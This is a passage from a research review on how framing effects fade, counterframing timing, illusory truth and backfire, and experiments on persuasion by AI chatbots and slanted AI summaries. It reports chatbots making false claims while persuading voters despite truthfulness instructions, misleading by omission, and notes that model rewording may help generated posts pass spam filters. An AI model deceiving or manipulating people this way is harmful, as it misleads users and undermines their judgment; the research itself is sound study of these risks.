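Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, followed people for longer. They recruited 3,571 participants online, according to a later *Errata*, and had most of them read one of five published opinion pieces that argued for libertarian policies. The pieces initially moved opinion by about half a standard deviation on average. About half of this effect was gone after ten days, but almost all of the rest remained after thirty. The researchers had expected a steady decline. They suggest that reading an argument makes it temporarily prominent but also gives people information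 that they retain. No participants read an opposing piece in the study, so the result shows only how the effect of an unanswered argument changes over time.

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) included opposing articles in a four-part study of news about climate change. About 2,898 Americans first read an accurate science article, which improved their factual understanding and made them more supportive of government action, according to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022). In the next two parts, some read another science article, while others read a skeptical opinion piece or a story about the partisan debate. The gains from the science coverage faded, and skeptical articles "all but eliminated" them, according to GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops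 Amid Skeptical Content*.

The climate study concerns factual beliefs as well as framing, so it is only partly a test of counterframes. It does show that the less accurate side can also benefit from speaking last, so the gain from answering a misleading frame can be lost if people see another misleading frame a week later.

The effects of partisan news can fade at different rates. In the marijuana study, the Fox News article's effect was at least as large two weeks later as on the first day, while the MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. In a later experiment on breaking up large technology companies, people who watched an MSNBC video favored breaking up an average of 0.49 more companies than people who watched a cooking video, and the difference was 0.23 a week later. People who watched a Fox News clip favored breaking up 0.31 fewer companies than the cooking-video group at first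 and 0.11 fewer after a week, when the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The same researchers tested whether a second dose adds to the first, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell. They calculated that a reliable test of the Fox News article would need at least 12,146 people, even with only three groups and generously assuming that the second dose has as much effect as the first. Studies that find no benefit from repetition may therefore have had too few participants to detect a small one.

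### The half-life of a frame

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size in every equal period, its half-life *h* is the time it takes to fall by half. An effect that starts at *E*₀ has this size after *t* days:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × (½)^(*t*/*h*)

Given the effect at two times, the half-life is

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*E*₀/*E*(*t*))

Suppose the public-safety story lowers support for the rally by 10 points and fades at Coppock's average rate, leaving 4.4 points after ten days. The half-life is 10 × 0.693 / ln(10/4.4), or about 8.4 days, so the effect would fall to 1.9 points by day 20 and less than 1 point by day 30. Support would recover almost completely within a month without a counterframe, so a counterframe would matter only if people had to decide sooner.

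The opinion pieces didn't behave this way. About 52% of their effect remained after ten days, and at a constant rate only 14% would have been left by day 30. The actual figure was 50%. A better description adds a floor *F*, the part of the effect that doesn't fade:

*E*(*t*) = *F* + (*E*₀ − *F*) × (½)^(*t*/*h*)

If a 10-point effect has a floor of 5 points and 5.2 points remain on day 10, the temporary part has shrunk from 5 points to 0.2. Its half-life is about 2.2 days, and the total effect is still 5 points on day 30. These estimates are rough because the study had only two follow-ups, and a very slow decline would look much the same as a floor. But if there is a floor, waiting removes only the temporary part, and the town stays at 45 unless something else changes it.

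The formulas also suggest that some of the recency effect in these experiments comes from when researchers measure opinions. Suppose a free-speech reply arrives on day 10, raises support by 10 points and fades in the same way as the safety story, with the same floor. If the two effects add up, support on day 10 is 50 − 5.2 + 10, or 54.8, and the reply seems to have more than offset the safety story. Ten days later, the reply has also faded to 5.2 points, and support is back to about 50. Druckman and colleagues measured final opinions in the same session as the last articles, before the newer frame had time to fade. A later survey might have found opinions closer to those of the control group.

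If the first frame has hardened people's views and the reply has only 40% of its normal effect, the reply raises support by 4 points at first and by about 2 in the long run. The first frame causes a lasting loss of 5 points, so support in the town settles at about 47. Support would have been close to 49 on day 10, so a survey taken that day would have made the reply look more successful than it was.

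## Repeating a counterframe, and when answering backfires

Someone who wants to undo a frame has to choose when to reply and how often. A quick reply arrives while the frame is fresh, but perhaps also while people are surest of the view it gave them. A late reply leaves the frame unanswered for weeks. In the main experiment on this question, replying at both times did less to undo the frame than replying once, at least among people who had formed a firm opinion at the start.

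### Early, late or both

Chong and Druckman reported that experiment in their 2013 paper *Counterframing Effects*. They again used the Patriot Act, framing it as a threat to civil liberties or, in the opposing frame, as valuable against terrorism. The study had 794 participants in 12 conditions. It ran over three sessions, with ten days between the first and second and about 14 days between the second and third. The counterframe came in the second session, the third or both. Some participants were encouraged to process information online, which means forming an overall judgment as they read, and others to rely on memory. A third group received no such instructions.

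The table covers online processors who read the civil-liberties frame first.

| Session with the counterframe | Days after the first frame | Movement toward the counterframe |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | 10 | 0.26 |
| Third only | about 24 | 0.94 |
| Second and third | 10 and about 24 | 0.37 |

*Opinions are on a 7-point scale.*

The late counterframe moved these people more than three times as far as the early one. The early one had longer to wear off, but fading can't explain the last row. People who read the counterframe for a second time in the final session moved only about 40% as far as people who read it then for the first time.

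Chong and Druckman attribute this to motivated reasoning, or looking for reasons to keep the view one already has, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, a 2011 working paper on the study. A reader who decides in the first session that the law threatens civil liberties still has that judgment in mind ten days later. The terrorism article prompts her to defend it, which brings her reasons back to mind and makes the judgment fresh again when the next article comes. If nothing challenges her in the second session, the judgment has three and a half weeks to weaken, and she then resists the reply less.

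Early replies did work on the memory-based and uninstructed groups. Chong and Druckman conclude that a counterframe works after any delay on people who form weak opinions, and that repeating it can increase its effect on them. The uninstructed group probably most resembles people reading ordinary news, so early replies may be a problem only with unusually engaged readers.

### Resistance is not backfire

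All three figures in the table are positive, although Chong and Druckman write that repeating a counterframe "can backfire". Online processors became more certain of their opinions and moved less, but on average they did not move away from the counterframe. In the town from the earlier example, the public-safety story lowers a resident's support for the rally from 50 to 40, and a free-speech reply would normally raise it to 47. She has resisted the reply if her support rises only to 41, and the reply has backfired if her support drops to 38.

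The difference between resistance and backfire matters when a sender is deciding whether to reply at all, because a reply that people resist still does slightly more good than silence, while one that backfires does harm. But a sender choosing between schedules can lose a good deal of the effect without any backfire. Among online processors, sending both the early and late counterframes reduced the effect by 0.57 points compared with sending the late one alone.

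That 0.57 is uncertain because each group had only 51 to 75 people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumption, but an ordinary one for a 7-point scale), two groups of 65 have to differ by about 0.52 to be significantly different on a conventional two-tailed test. The advantage of the late reply alone over two replies only just passes, and the gap between 0.26 and 0.37 could easily be noise. Chong and Druckman used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction and lower the threshold to about 0.43. The study also covered only one law, which most Americans had already heard something about.

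Even the early reply took ten days, and by then online processors had long since made up their minds. An automated system could answer within minutes, possibly before readers have formed a judgment to defend. Experiments in which people read both frames together are a better guide to that case.

### A second copy of the same frame

*Same News Frames, Different Issues* (Shehata, Glogger and colleagues, 2024) tested repetition on a larger and more representative group. The 1,956 participants in Sweden came from a panel originally drawn by random sampling, and a professional journalist helped write the articles. Half the articles were about climate change and half were about antimicrobial resistance, the spread of bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Each presented its problem in terms of either economic costs or public health. Participants read one article, and ten days later they read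 another with the same frame, another with the other frame, or nothing.

The researchers measured how people thought about the problem, not whether they favored any policy. They asked people to rate how strongly the problem would affect the economy, from 1 to 7. They also asked people to name the largest problem it would cause, and counted answers that mentioned the economy or costs.

Reading an economic article raised the first measure by 0.38 points and the share of people who named an economic problem from 2% to 7%. Ten days later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect among people who had read nothing further. Those who read a second economic article rated the economic impact 0.24 points higher than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who read a health article and then an economic one rated it 0.30 points higher than the control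 group, a significant difference. On the open question, both sequences roughly tripled the odds of an economic answer.

A second copy therefore renewed the frame's effect without adding to it, and an opposing article ten days earlier gave no protection. On this evidence, neither an attacker nor a defender can build up a lead by repetition, and both have to keep publishing to hold one. In the health care experiment, by contrast, further articles with the first frame left people more certain and harder to persuade. Shehata and colleagues think their readers put little effort into processing the articles and followed the latest one.

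Certainty also mattered in Sweden. In the researchers' model, an economic article raised the rating by about 0.47 points among people who started out least certain about the issue, and by about 0.17 among those who started out most certain. Familiarity with the issue also gave some protection. An economic article multiplied the odds of an economic answer by about ten for antimicrobial resistance, but only by about two for climate change, the more familiar issue. The 7-point measure showed no such gap between the issues.

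The study is weaker evidence about counterframes than its terminology suggests. Shehata and colleagues call the mixed sequences counterframing, but the articles in them don't take opposing positions. One is about deaths from resistant bacteria and the other is about their cost. Both present the problem as grave, and a reader could accept both. The researchers also did not preregister their hypotheses, and two articles are far fewer than people see during a real campaign.

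### What repetition does for the attacker

Repetition can also affect whether people believe the statements in a frame. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, measured how this builds up. In their first experiment, 51 people read trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to nine times. A week later they gave the familiar statements an average of 4.49 for truthfulness on a 6-point scale and gave new ones 3.76. A second experiment went up to 27 repetitions. Ratings kept rising, but each repetition added less than the one before, roughly along a logarithmic curve:

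*T*(*n*) = *T*₀ + *b* × ln(1 + *n*)

*T*₀ is the rating of a new statement, *n* is the number of earlier exposures and *b* sets the size of the effect. Nine exposures add 2.30*b* and 27 exposures add 3.33*b*, so a side that repeats its message a third as often still gets about 69% of the benefit. If the curve holds for political claims, a defender can become nearly as familiar as an attacker without matching its volume, and being outnumbered is much less harmful than getting no exposure.

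A flood of generated posts usually involves many accounts and many wordings, but Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* suggests that one persistent account would be about as convincing. The study tested the effects of varying the source and the wording, using true news headlines in three experiments totaling 718 people. In the third, some headlines appeared three times in identical words from one person, and others appeared in three paraphrases from three different people. On a 6-point truth scale, new headlines averaged 3.64, the single-source ones 3.81 and the multiple-source ones 3.82. Participants could tell to some extent that more people had shared the multiple-source headlines, but this made no difference to what they believed. A language model's rewording may still help such posts pass a spam filter.

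Disagreeing with a claim doesn't protect people from the effect of repetition either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people a set of claims and asked them 15 minutes later to rate those claims and some new ones. Participants who accepted climate science rated skeptical claims lower overall, but one earlier exposure raised ratings of skeptical and scientific claims by similar amounts, around half a point on a 6-point scale. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) found much smaller gains in a registered replication with 296 people. One earlier exposure raised ratings of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 and of equally plausible false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

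These findings concern whether people think a statement is true. A frame affects how much weight people give a consideration, and the trivia experiments don't show that familiarity increases that weight.

Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, came closer to framing by repeating opinions as well as facts to 552 people across three experiments. When participants first sorted statements by topic, they later rated the repeated ones as truer, including opinions. When they first had to say whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, the effect disappeared for opinions they had recognized as such, and reversed for general opinions (as opposed to social and political ones). Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, likewise found that repeating advertising claims had no effect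 when people concentrated on accuracy. People scrolling through a feed rarely concentrate on accuracy or sort facts from opinions, so repeated slanted posts probably keep some of their advantage there.

*The trajectory of truth* (2021), a longitudinal study by Henderson and two colleagues, found that the advantage also shrinks with time. An attacker who stops posting loses part of that advantage, much as the effect of a single frame fades. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (2026) cites earlier work in which spaced repetitions had stronger effects, which suggests that a steady campaign works better than a single burst.

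Repetition can also make a sender look pushy. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system repeated, one to seven times, that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Familiarity made the statement more believable, but readers also noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. An openly labeled reply under every post on a subject is a more obvious attempt to persuade than posts that look like the unprompted remarks of many different people, so this effect may hurt the honest side more.

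### Does answering spread the original?

A reply usually has to mention the message it answers, which exposes people to that message again. If familiarity makes claims seem truer, a correction could strengthen the myth it quotes. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire. A 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues seemed to find backfire when it presented vaccine myths beside the facts.

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports a failed attempt to reproduce that backfire effect. The researchers added a condition that listed the myths, labeled as myths, without giving the facts. This should be especially likely to backfire because it leaves readers with little to remember except the myth. They questioned people before the correction, immediately after it and a week later, and measured each outcome with several questions instead of one.

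The risk is smaller for a counterframe in that a free-speech reply needn't repeat any false claim about the rally. But it is larger in that much of a frame's effect comes from prominence. If the reply opens by conceding that many residents worry about violence, it makes that worry more prominent. It can avoid most of this effect by opening with free speech instead.

### The search for backfire

The better-known worry is that a correction that offends people's politics will strengthen their false belief. It comes from an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and published in 2010, in which conservatives who read a correction of a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq believed the claim more. When Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006, conservatives moved toward the facts. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) reports that they attributed the change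 to the war's declining importance to conservatives. The paper's own two experiments found no such backfire either. Belief in the false statements stayed below its starting level after people read an explanation.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who later worked with Nyhan on the climate news study, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarized issues on which backfire should have been easiest to find, but no correction produced it.

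*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (2024) summarizes several explanations from a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues for why some experiments found backfire. Most of those studies had measured belief with a single question. Answers to one question vary for reasons unrelated to belief, and a researcher who divides a sample into several political groups will sometimes see one group move the wrong way by chance. Participants may also guess what the study is about and answer accordingly. In some research on memory updating, nearly all participants guessed correctly.

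The 2024 paper is itself a partial exception. The researchers tested a message that is closer to a frame than a correction is, presenting environmental protection as a way to preserve the existing social system in order to appeal to conservatives. They found some evidence that it weakened left-wing participants' intentions to act for the environment, but they add that the objection about measurement could apply to their own results.

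Nyhan came to think that later research and media coverage had exaggerated the original finding, as he argues in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021). False beliefs typically last for years after they are debunked. Nyhan thinks the way to reduce them is to target corrections better and, above all, to cut back the cues from politicians and the media that keep reinforcing them.

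More recent disputes are about how well corrections work. In a meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín combined 245 estimates from 75 studies of science misinformation and concluded that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful (*d* = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), the meta-analysis team put the effect of a correction at *d* = 0.39 and distinguished it from a separate measure of how far misinformation persists. The difference between 0.11 and 0.39 matters to anyone designing corrections, but both averages are in the direction of the correction.

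Even when the average effect is positive, some people may move the other way. For corrections, tests on the political groups in which researchers expected this harm make it less likely, but they can't rule it out for every individual.

There is less direct evidence on frames, but it points the same way. Like Chong and Druckman's online processors, the four groups in the health care experiment whose views had hardened still moved slightly toward the final frame, by 0.21 to 0.37 points on average. Part of that movement may be the first frame's effect wearing off. Public replies to hateful posts are a different case, and one trial of counterspeech had adverse results.

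### Timing a reply without knowing the audience

A sender can rarely tell who holds a firm opinion. Chong and Druckman doubt that any single strategy can work on everyone, since what succeeds with people who have weak attitudes may be counterproductive with those who have strong ones. Still, if only final opinion matters, the choice between one late reply and two can be written as a simple calculation.

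Let *p* be the share of the audience with firm opinions, and let *g* be the extra movement that an early reply adds to a late one among everybody else. Among the firm group, the early reply costs 0.57 points. Sending both is better on average when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > 0.57 × *p*

which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + 0.57). If *g* is 0.3 points, two replies are better as long as fewer than about a third of the audience hold firm opinions. If *g* is only 0.1, the limit is about 15%. Both values of *g* are invented, and the 0.57 is itself uncertain. But the formula does suggest answering early and again later on an obscure zoning question, and being more sparing on an issue that people have argued about for years.

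The calculation leaves out what happens while the sender waits. If the town votes on the rally on day 15, a reply planned for day 24 comes too late, and an early reply would be better even if it gained only 0.26 points. People may also act on the frame or pass it on before the reply arrives. Waiting helps only if the first opinion weakens, which may not happen if people choose their own reading, as some did in the health care experiment, or if the attacker keeps posting.

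Where a platform can put the reply beside the original, that is still the best time to reply. After that, a sender who knows when people will decide has some reason to wait until shortly before then, particularly if the issue is divisive and the attacker has gone quiet. The reply's effect will then have had little time to fade. Without a known decision date, an early reply is probably better, since it worked on people who had received no instructions about how to read.

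In either case, extra copies usually help more when they go to people who haven't seen the reply. The first few exposures bring most of the gain from familiarity, and further ones risk irritating readers or prompting committed opponents to rehearse their case. A sender with a large audience could also test different delays by assigning them at random and surveying people some weeks after the last reply.

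## How strongly AI-written framing moves people

The further a frame moves people, the more a counterframe has to undo. In the largest experiments, one conversation with a chatbot shifted opinion by about 10 points or more on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as the invented public-safety story did in the town. One-sided text from a model had a smaller effect. Most of this research tests persuasion in general, and only a few experiments isolate the effect of a slanted article or summary.

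### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the 2025 tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, some adults in Britain discussed a political issue with a model that argued for one side, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Others read only a 200-word message from a model. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a message alone (41% more), and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further (52% more). These figures imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction or from tailoring messages to the reader, but Hackenburg and colleagues think that smaller studies like this one understated the effect of conversation.

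Tailoring also added little in the larger tests, where models with information about the person they were talking to gained 0.43 points on average. Model size mattered more, and each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.59 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more still. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.50 points apart. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, producing that gap would take about 160 times as much computation.

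Adapting a small open model for persuasion also raised its effect from about 6 points to 9 and made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups with little money could therefore use a highly persuasive model on either side of an issue. Because tailoring adds so little, defenders lose very little by sending everyone the same counterframe.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, is probably the closest of the eight to framing in the strict sense, and it did worse than the general instruction. Much of a chatbot's effect may therefore come from telling people things they didn't know, and a counterframe that only shifts emphasis could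 leave that part of the effect intact.

Greater persuasiveness could come with a large loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it concentrated on information. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, though, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information.

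A rough calculation suggests that removing every false claim from AI-written persuasion would still leave most of the shift in opinion for a counterframe to address. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinion by 15.9 points. In conversations using that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the six or seven false claims would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points, though the rate is only a correlation.

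*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares chatbots with real campaign advertisements. Conversations raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, which gave them more room to make their case. Concentrating on information didn't help every model in this study, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

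### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

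| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a non-political chat. The coached debaters faced the AI in a later experiment, in which its effect was slightly larger.*

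For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI normally answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

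Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's usual lead to the amount of information it delivers. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made about five per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12.

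Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with how strongly participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. An honest persuader therefore gets little credit for honesty, at least within a single conversation.

Because social media posts are usually short, a model's posts may be no more persuasive there than a skilled person's. The model's advantage would be that it can write thousands of them at almost no cost. In private chats, however, campaign volunteers who typed their own replies to people who had just talked to an opposing chatbot would be less persuasive than the chatbot.

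The AI also changed behavior more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing has a negligible average effect on behavior, but a persuasive conversation about a small, immediate donation is a much more direct appeal than most frames.

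### Voters in three countries

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, so elections are a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

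The American effects are much smaller than the others, although the larger one is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Americans had probably long since made up their minds about Trump and Harris. If so, a counterframe in such a race would have less persuasion to undo, but voters would also resist it more.

Some of the study's results look larger than the shift a counterframe would have to cancel. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.43 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Mark Carney than those who talked to the chatbot for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre, but the two groups had moved in opposite directions. Support for Carney in the first group rose by 4.99 points during the conversation, so a reply to the pro-Carney chatbot would have to undo about 5 points.

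The pro-Poilievre chatbot was also more persuasive when it could use facts and evidence, raising his support by 7.20 points, compared with only 2.46 when the researchers told it not to use them. The chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had been told to remain truthful.

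### How much is left after months

Part of the effect outlasts the conversation. In the 2025 tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion caused by talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month.

The 2026 study followed people for longer. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

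The two sets of results fit an effect that fades to a lasting floor better than one with a constant half-life. If 39% of an effect remains after 30 days and fading continues at the same rate, the half-life is about 22 days and almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. Treating that 14% as permanent gives the temporary part a half-life of about 17 days. A 12.9-point effect would then be about 10 points after a week, 5 after a month and just under 2 after ten months. These estimates are rough because the studies used different models and issues. The remaining 14% could also still be fading slowly.

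On these figures, the shift a counterframe has to undo is five times as large the week before a vote as it is the following year. A lasting 2-point shift across the whole electorate could still matter in a close contest, but this shift applies only to people who had the conversation. It also comes from a single conversation, and it is not yet clear whether repeated conversations would increase it or only renew it.

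### Slanted news and summaries

Far more people will read AI-written text than will argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median length of the policy conversations in 2026. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice when a model slants an article. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a news story about emergency managers preparing for less help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Each of 180 people read one of four versions, which were either calm or emotional and either balanced or one-sided, and another 45 read the original.

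Readers rated the original article and the calm, one-sided version almost the same for bias, at 5.00 and 5.02 on a 7-point scale. Their trustworthiness ratings, 5.38 and 5.20, did not differ significantly. Emotional wording had a clearer effect on feelings. Disgust averaged 2.62 on a 5-point scale among people who read the original and 3.36 among those who read either emotional version. When the researchers later revealed that a model had rewritten the article, trust fell by about a quarter of a point.

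The experiment is a weak test of slant, though. The researchers measured the mix of favorable, neutral and unfavorable sentences in each article with a score that peaks at 1.58 when the three are equally common. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37 and the one-sided ones 1.30 and 1.22, so by this measure the one-sided articles were still quite mixed. With 45 readers per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or larger between two versions. The researchers also didn't ask readers what they thought of disaster policy. The experiment therefore suggests that readers can miss a slant, but it doesn't show whether the slant persuades them.

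Xu and colleagues measured the persuasive effect of AI summaries on mock search pages in an experiment with 2,004 participants. Compared with people who saw no summary, those whose summary stressed benefits had attitudes 0.38 points more favorable (*d* = 0.25), and those whose summary stressed harms had attitudes 0.40 points less favorable (*d* = 0.27). The harm-focused summaries also reduced intentions to act and support for related policies by about a third of a point each, while the benefit-focused summaries had no detectable effect on either. This looks like the negativity bias that Boydstun and colleagues found, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant.

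A harm-focused summary lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. The gap was smaller for benefit-focused summaries and could have been due to chance. So if a search engine put a slanted summary at the top and an equally good reply further down, the reply might not fully offset the summary, even for people who saw both.

These effects are similar to Shu and colleagues' result for liberal summaries of American history, *d* = 0.28. The 7-point effect of the 200-word messages would also be *d* = 0.28 if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the town. Reading one slanted AI text therefore seems to move people by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Framing experiments with human writers have usually found effects at least as large, with an average of 0.41 in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis. The experiments differ too much in topic and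 method for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that AI-written frames need an unusually powerful reply.

Not every AI summary contains a frame to counter. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark of framing in model-written news summaries, found elevated levels of framing even in summaries about science and public health. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* found that summaries usually made coverage less slanted, especially coverage of international affairs. A system that automatically attached a counterframe to every AI summary would therefore sometimes add slant to a neutral text.

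### How true facts can mislead

A persuader who uses only accurate statements can still mislead people by leaving others out. The supplementary material from Lin and colleagues contains several examples. One chatbot told a voter worried about Social Security and Medicare that Trump had publicly promised not to cut them. An AI fact-checker rated this 75 out of 100 for accuracy because Trump had made the promise, but he had earlier suggested he was open to cuts, and his past budgets had proposed spending less on Medicare. Another chatbot correctly explained a proposed tax on the unrealized gains of very wealthy households. Its explanation scored 95, although the fact-checker noted that it dwelt on the drawbacks and favored Trump's policies by comparison.

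Khatiwada and colleagues' reviewers found a similar omission in an article left out of the main experiment. It was about a travel ban and an attack by an Egyptian man. Egypt was not on the list of banned countries, which is an obvious problem for anyone citing the attack to support the ban. The rewritten version omitted the man's nationality, so readers could not see the problem.

Omission works because people tend to treat what they hear as a fair sample of what there is to know. Suppose there are 20 equally important facts about the rally, ten for allowing it and ten against, and a resident knows none of them. A simple rule for estimating a proportion from a sample, called Laplace's rule of succession, gives

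share of facts against the rally = (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *f* + 2)

where *a* is the number of facts against it that she has heard and *f* is the number in favor. If a chatbot gives her six facts against and none in favor, she will estimate that 7/8 of the facts, or 88%, are against the rally. All six facts are true. Her mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose them without regard to which side they helped.

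In the same model, three facts would have brought her estimate to 80%, so each additional fact helps the persuader less than the one before. A reply with six facts in favor brings her estimate back to 50%, while a reply with only three leaves it at 64%. A counterframe may therefore need to supply about as much information as the original did, which a short note under a long article can't do. In the model, every fact is equally convincing, but Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest that one strong point can outweigh two weak ones. A short reply might therefore succeed if it contains the most important fact that the first message left out.

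### What these experiments have in common

Nearly all the participants were volunteers paid to read or talk about politics. In the election experiments, they also knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them. People scrolling through a feed pay much less attention, and most will never start a political conversation with a chatbot. The effects in ordinary life are therefore probably smaller on average, but a counterframe would face the same inattention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach may determine which frame prevails more often than persuasiveness does.

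Most of the experiments also showed each person only one side. Even the election studies, which had a chatbot for each candidate, assigned each voter to only one chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people may have already heard the opposing case or may hear it the same day, which would reduce the shift in their views before any automated counterframe reached them.

Finally, most of the studies measured opinions immediately after exposure, when the effect is largest. None of the experiments on slanted articles or summaries followed readers for weeks. If those effects fade as quickly as the effects of conversation do, the shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would shrink by more than half within a month, even without counterframing.

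### Two AIs arguing at the same time

Researchers have tested opposing AI persuaders on the same people, but on questions of fact. In this method, called debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. It comes from work on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants read two statements about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, and chose the one they thought was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

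Other participants talked to a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The AI could still have persuaded many people, because it argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

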